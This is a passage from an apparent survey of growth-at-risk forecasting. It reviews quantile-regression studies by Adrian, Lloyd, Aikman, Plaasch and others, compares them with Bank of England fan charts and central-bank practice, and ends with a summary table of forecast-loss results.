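Q(τ|xᵢₜ) = αᵢ(τ) + xᵢₜ′βₕ(τ)

The slopes β are the same in every country, but each country has its own intercept αᵢ, called a fixed effect. Adrian and colleagues used this method to study the term structure of growth-at-risk, or how the 5% quantile changes with the forecast horizon. They had 1,600 country-quarters, so about 80 outcomes should fall below a correct 5% quantile, compared with about seven for one country.

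The 80 outcomes are not independent, because the 2008 crisis hit most of the countries at once. Adrian and colleagues calculated standard errors assuming that errors are uncorrelated across countries, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report. *Cross sectional dependence in growth at risk* allows for common movement across 24 countries and reports better performance in and out of sample.

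The slopes also have a subscript h because researchers estimate a separate regression for each horizon, a method called local projection. For a two-year forecast, they regress average growth over eight quarters directly on conditions at the start. Unlike the repeated one-quarter simulations of Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, this method can detect an effect that appears only after a year or more. But the estimates are noisier, and the growth windows overlap. At a three-year horizon, neighbouring windows share eleven of their twelve quarters.

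### The term structure of growth-at-risk

Adrian and colleagues studied 11 advanced economies, including the US, Japan, Germany and the UK, with data from 1973 to 2017 for most of them. Their predictors were current growth, inflation, the growth of private credit relative to GDP, and a financial conditions index. They built the index separately for each country from up to 17 series, such as bond spreads and share price volatility. They also included a credit boom indicator, which equals one when financial conditions are among the loosest 30% of observations and credit growth is among the fastest 30%. The indicator equals one in 8% of the sample.

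They found that looser financial conditions go with a higher 5% quantile at short horizons but a lower one from about nine quarters onwards. A credit boom strengthens this reversal. When conditions were in the loosest 1% and credit was booming, the 5% quantile was about 1% at short horizons but below −2% for average growth over eight quarters. When conditions were average, the quantile rose with the horizon and levelled out at about −0.5%. Very tight conditions gave the lowest quantile at short horizons, below −6%, but at longer horizons it rose to about the same level as under average conditions.

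The median moved much less. In a boom with loose conditions, it was about half a point higher than under average conditions at first and slightly lower later. These figures are averages over the whole horizon, so they understate how weak the later quarters are. If loose conditions add 1 point to mean growth in the first year but leave the three-year average unchanged, they must lower growth by an average of half a point a year over the next two years.

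Changes in the mean and volatility of growth can produce the reversal without a change in the shape of the distribution. Adrian and colleagues also regressed growth on the same predictors by OLS, regressed the logarithm of the squared errors on those predictors, and computed the 5% quantile from a normal distribution. The results had very similar term structures. In this mean-based model, loose conditions first raise growth and lower volatility, then volatility increases as the boost to growth fades.

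The mean-based model gave less negative 5% quantiles, which Adrian and colleagues attribute to its stronger assumptions about the distribution. The calculation may also contribute. They describe converting the fitted log of the squared error directly into a standard deviation, but for normal errors that log is on average 1.27 below the log of the variance. Without a correction, the method understates the standard deviation by almost half.

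Because markets might simply react to bad news sooner than GDP does, Adrian and colleagues isolated shocks to the default risk of individual large financial companies and used them as an instrument for default risk in the whole financial sector. The reversal persisted in nine countries between 1999 and 2015. This supports a causal role for financial conditions, but the test did not measure forecast accuracy.

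All these estimates are in-sample. A forecaster in 2006 would have had to estimate the effect of a credit boom without knowing about the crisis that followed. When Adrian and colleagues replaced the data for 2008 and 2009 with averages of neighbouring values, or left out 2005 to 2009, the reversal became weaker but did not disappear. The boom indicator also uses thresholds from the full sample and equals one in only about 12 quarters per country, so its slope depends on a few episodes.

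### Credit growth at the median and in the tail

*When Growth-at-Risk Hits the Fan* (Lloyd, Mantoan and Manuel, 2023), a preliminary draft by Bank of England economists, estimates similar regressions for 13 advanced economies from 1981 to 2018. It separates credit growth from share price volatility, and domestic credit from foreign credit. The foreign measure weights other countries by trade, as in *Foreign vulnerabilities, domestic risks* (Lloyd, Manuel and Panchev). The table gives the in-sample slopes on credit growth.

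| Predictor and quantile | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic credit, 5% | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| Domestic credit, median | −0.45 | −0.52 | −0.47 |
| Foreign credit, 5% | −0.60 | −0.66 | −0.43 |
| Foreign credit, median | −0.19 | −0.36 | −0.37 |

Domestic credit growth has about the same slope at the 5% quantile and the median, so its effect looks like a location shift. Weak growth may be common rather than rare after a credit boom, and a mean forecast that included domestic credit growth would capture much of the effect. Foreign credit looks more like a predictor of the tail, at least for the first two years. But its one-year slope at the 5% quantile is not significant at the 10% level, so the evidence that it affects the tail more than the median is weak.

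### Fan charts against quantile regressions

The Bank of England has published fan charts for GDP growth since November 1997. Each uses a two-piece normal distribution, which joins halves of two normal distributions at the mode, the most likely growth rate. The Monetary Policy Committee sets the mode with the help of forecasting models. It bases the width on past forecast errors and its own judgment, and uses judgment to set the skew. A fan chart therefore resembles a mean-based benchmark with a changing error band, but a committee decides how the band changes.

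Lloyd and colleagues compared the fan charts with out-of-sample forecasts from their panel quantile regression, which uses only share price volatility, the three-year change in credit relative to GDP, and past growth. The target is UK growth over the four quarters that end at the forecast horizon. They also built a forecast that combines the fan chart's mode with the quantile model's width and skew. The table gives tick losses relative to the fan chart, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

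| Horizon | Quantile model: 5% | Quantile model: median | Combined: 5% | Combined: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.74 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 1.24 |
| One year | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Two years | 0.76 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Three years | 0.74 | 1.24 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The quantile model forecast the lower tail better than the fan charts at every horizon, but by only 4% at one year. The fan charts were clearly better at the median. Before the financial crisis, the quantile model showed more uncertainty and more downside skew than the fan charts, partly because UK credit was growing quickly. After the crisis, it repeatedly overpredicted growth, possibly because it missed the slowdown in the UK's potential growth.

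The combined forecast is a better test of whether the tail has information of its own, because it keeps the fan chart's mode, so any gain must come from the width and skew. At two and three years, it lowered the loss at the 5% quantile by about a quarter and was about as accurate as the fan chart at the median. It also improved calibration at horizons of a year or more.

If the fan charts were too narrow or too symmetric on average, a permanently wider or more skewed band might have achieved much of this gain without predicting when risk was high. Lloyd and colleagues did not test such a band or report significance tests, and their evaluation period, which ends in 2018, contains only one deep UK recession.

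The gain also depends on how the model treats differences between countries. Lloyd and colleagues gave each country one fixed effect that shifts all its quantiles equally. For the same predictor values, the distance between quantiles is then the same in every country, so the estimate of the UK's tail uses the crises of all 13 countries. They chose this version because it did best out of sample, so the comparison with the fan charts may overstate its advantage. With a separate fixed effect for each country and quantile, the published losses imply a gain at the 5% quantile of only about 3% at two years and 7% at three. A model estimated on UK data alone had losses roughly 65% and 75% higher than the fan charts' at those horizons.

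Lloyd and Mantoan returned to the question with other economists in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025), a work in progress that compares fan charts with a UK quantile regression from 2004 to early 2025. The predictors include the CISS, the three-year change in global credit relative to GDP, and import fuel prices. The test statistics for the left tail were −0.19 at one year, −1.53 at two and −0.12 at three. Negative values favour the quantile regression, but none of the three is significant at the 5% level. Joint calibration tests across horizons rejected the quantile regression in all three versions and the fan charts in two. For the tail, these results point in the same direction as the earlier ones but are much weaker.

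### Combining indicators and staff forecasts

Economists at the European Central Bank and national central banks also combine quantile-based risk estimates with a separate central forecast. In *Macro-at-Risk in the euro area*, Chahad, Mogliani and colleagues estimate distributions with quantile regressions, then shift them to centre them on the staff's forecasts. They select predictors from about 350 indicators, allowing up to five per model, each from a different group.

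At all horizons, models with indicators from several groups gave more accurate density forecasts than models with a single indicator. Financial conditions were most useful at short horizons, while external factors and measures of uncertainty tended to do better at medium horizons. The best predictor of a slump next quarter may therefore be poor at predicting one two years ahead. Both kinds of model are quantile regressions, so the gain from using several groups of indicators could come from better forecasts of the mean as well as of the tails.

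The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors financial stability, uses growth-at-risk alongside distributions from the ECB's survey of professional forecasters. ESRB (2025) describes one-year-ahead distributions from both quantile methods and the survey. Each can be used to check the other, since survey participants can take account of a new risk that has no close precedent in the data.

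Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2024), in *Quantile combination*, combined nine quantile regressions for US growth, each with past growth and one other predictor. Each model's weight at a given quantile is inversely proportional to its past tick loss at that quantile. For example, two models with average losses of 0.2 and 0.3 at the 10% quantile get weights of 0.6 and 0.4 there, but their weights at the median can be quite different.

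Aastveit and colleagues forecast growth one and four quarters ahead from 1993 to 2019 with real-time data. Their combined forecast beat standard methods that give each model a single weight, especially in the tails. Housing investment, building permits and consumer sentiment also predicted the lower quantiles better than the NFCI did. They left out quantiles below 10% because estimation error there would make the weights unreliable. They did not compare their combined forecast with a mean forecast with an error band.

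### Choosing a model for Germany

The Bundesbank's model forecasts only one quarter ahead, but it shows how much judgment goes into choosing a specification. Plaasch and Röthig (2025), in *A Growth-at-Risk model for the German economy*, compared 200 combinations of predictors. They started with the two latest growth rates, then added business confidence and indicators of financial stress, the financial cycle and foreign financial conditions. They re-estimated each model every quarter from 2013 to mid-2023 with the data available at the time, and ranked the models by tick loss at the 5% and 10% quantiles. They also checked how well each model fitted the financial crisis and whether its coefficients were stable and had plausible signs.

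Plaasch and Röthig focused on the 10% quantile because the coefficients for the 5% quantile changed much more as new data arrived and often switched sign. They therefore could not interpret the effect of each predictor consistently at the 5% quantile. Their preferred model uses the two growth rates, business confidence, a German financial stress index and the NFCI. The table shows its out-of-sample rank among the 200 models.

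| Model | 5% quantile | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | Top 6% | Top 2.5% |
| Past growth and NFCI | Top 15% | Top 16% |
| Past growth only | Top 26% | Top 32% |

Ranks do not show how large the differences in loss are or whether they are significant. Plaasch and Röthig removed six pandemic quarters, leaving 36 for evaluation, so only about four outcomes should fall below a correct 10% quantile. They also chose the model using the same quarters on which they report its rank. With 200 candidates and so few tail outcomes, some models would rank near the top by luck. None of the benchmarks is a mean forecast with an error band.

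The model's forecast for the second quarter of 2025 had about the same median as its forecast for the same quarter of 2023, but a less severe left tail. Plaasch and Röthig attribute the less severe tail to better financial conditions. But their data ended in March 2025, so the forecast did not reflect the market turmoil that followed.

### Risk around the IMF's baseline

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, presents risks around a baseline forecast. According to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), the baseline for world growth in 2026 is 3.1%. The baseline assumes an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027.

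A separate box on risk contains a chart of forecast uncertainty around global growth and inflation. It also uses scenarios, including one for commodity and bond markets, to show how specific shocks would change GDP and other variables. The chart and table titles do not identify a quantile method. The uncertainty chart could be based on quantile regressions, past forecast errors or simulations of an economic model, so it does not establish that the IMF uses growth-at-risk for its global forecast.

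A scenario might show that higher oil prices and bond yields would lower growth by 1 point, without giving the probability of those events, while a 5% quantile forecast gives a probability but does not explain what would cause the slump. Chahad and colleagues cite the IMF's use of growth-at-risk elsewhere, in its work on financial stability and on monitoring individual countries.

### Results at one year or more

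The table compares results for horizons of a year or more. Percentages are changes in loss relative to the benchmark. The studies differ in their periods, data vintages and loss measures, so the percentages are not a ranking of the methods.

| Study | Target | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian and colleagues | Growth in 11 countries, up to three years | None (in-sample) | Effect of loose financial conditions on the 5% quantile reverses |
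| Lloyd and colleagues, quantile model | UK growth, one to three years | Fan charts | 5% loss 4% to 27% lower; median loss 14% to 28% higher |
| Lloyd and colleagues, combined forecast | UK growth, one to three years | Fan charts | 5% loss 12% to 25% lower; median loss between 2% lower and 9% higher |
| Aikman and colleagues | UK growth, one to three years | Fan charts | Left tail slightly better, not significant |
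| Chahad and colleagues | Euro-area growth, short and medium horizons | Single-indicator quantile regressions | Several indicators together more accurate |
| Aastveit and colleagues | US growth, four quarters ahead | Standard forecast combinations | More accurate, especially in the tails |
| Mitchell and colleagues, repeating *Vulnerable Growth* | US growth, one year | Quantile model without the NFCI | CRPS about 2% higher |
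| Plagborg-Møller and colleagues | US growth, four quarters | Quantile model without the financial factor | Almost no gain |
| Ortiz and Rodrigo | US growth, four quarters | Growth and 123 series, without the dissent index | Central loss 5.6% lower; no gain in lower quantiles |
| Amburgey and McCracken | US growth, four quarters | Quantile autoregression | 5% loss 47% lower; median loss 9% higher |
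| Alessandri and colleagues | Italian growth, 12 months | Quantile regression on current growth | Lower-tail loss 23% lower with the Bank of Italy index |
| Carriero and colleagues, mean-based VARs | US growth, one year | Quantile regression with the NFCI | 5% loss 10% to 12% lower, not significant |
| Delle Monache and colleagues | US growth, one year | Autoregression with GARCH errors | Low-quantile loss 38% lower; mean squared error 31% lower |
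| Surprenant | 112 monthly US series, up to 12 months | VARs with constant or changing variance | Tails often better, most often against constant variance |
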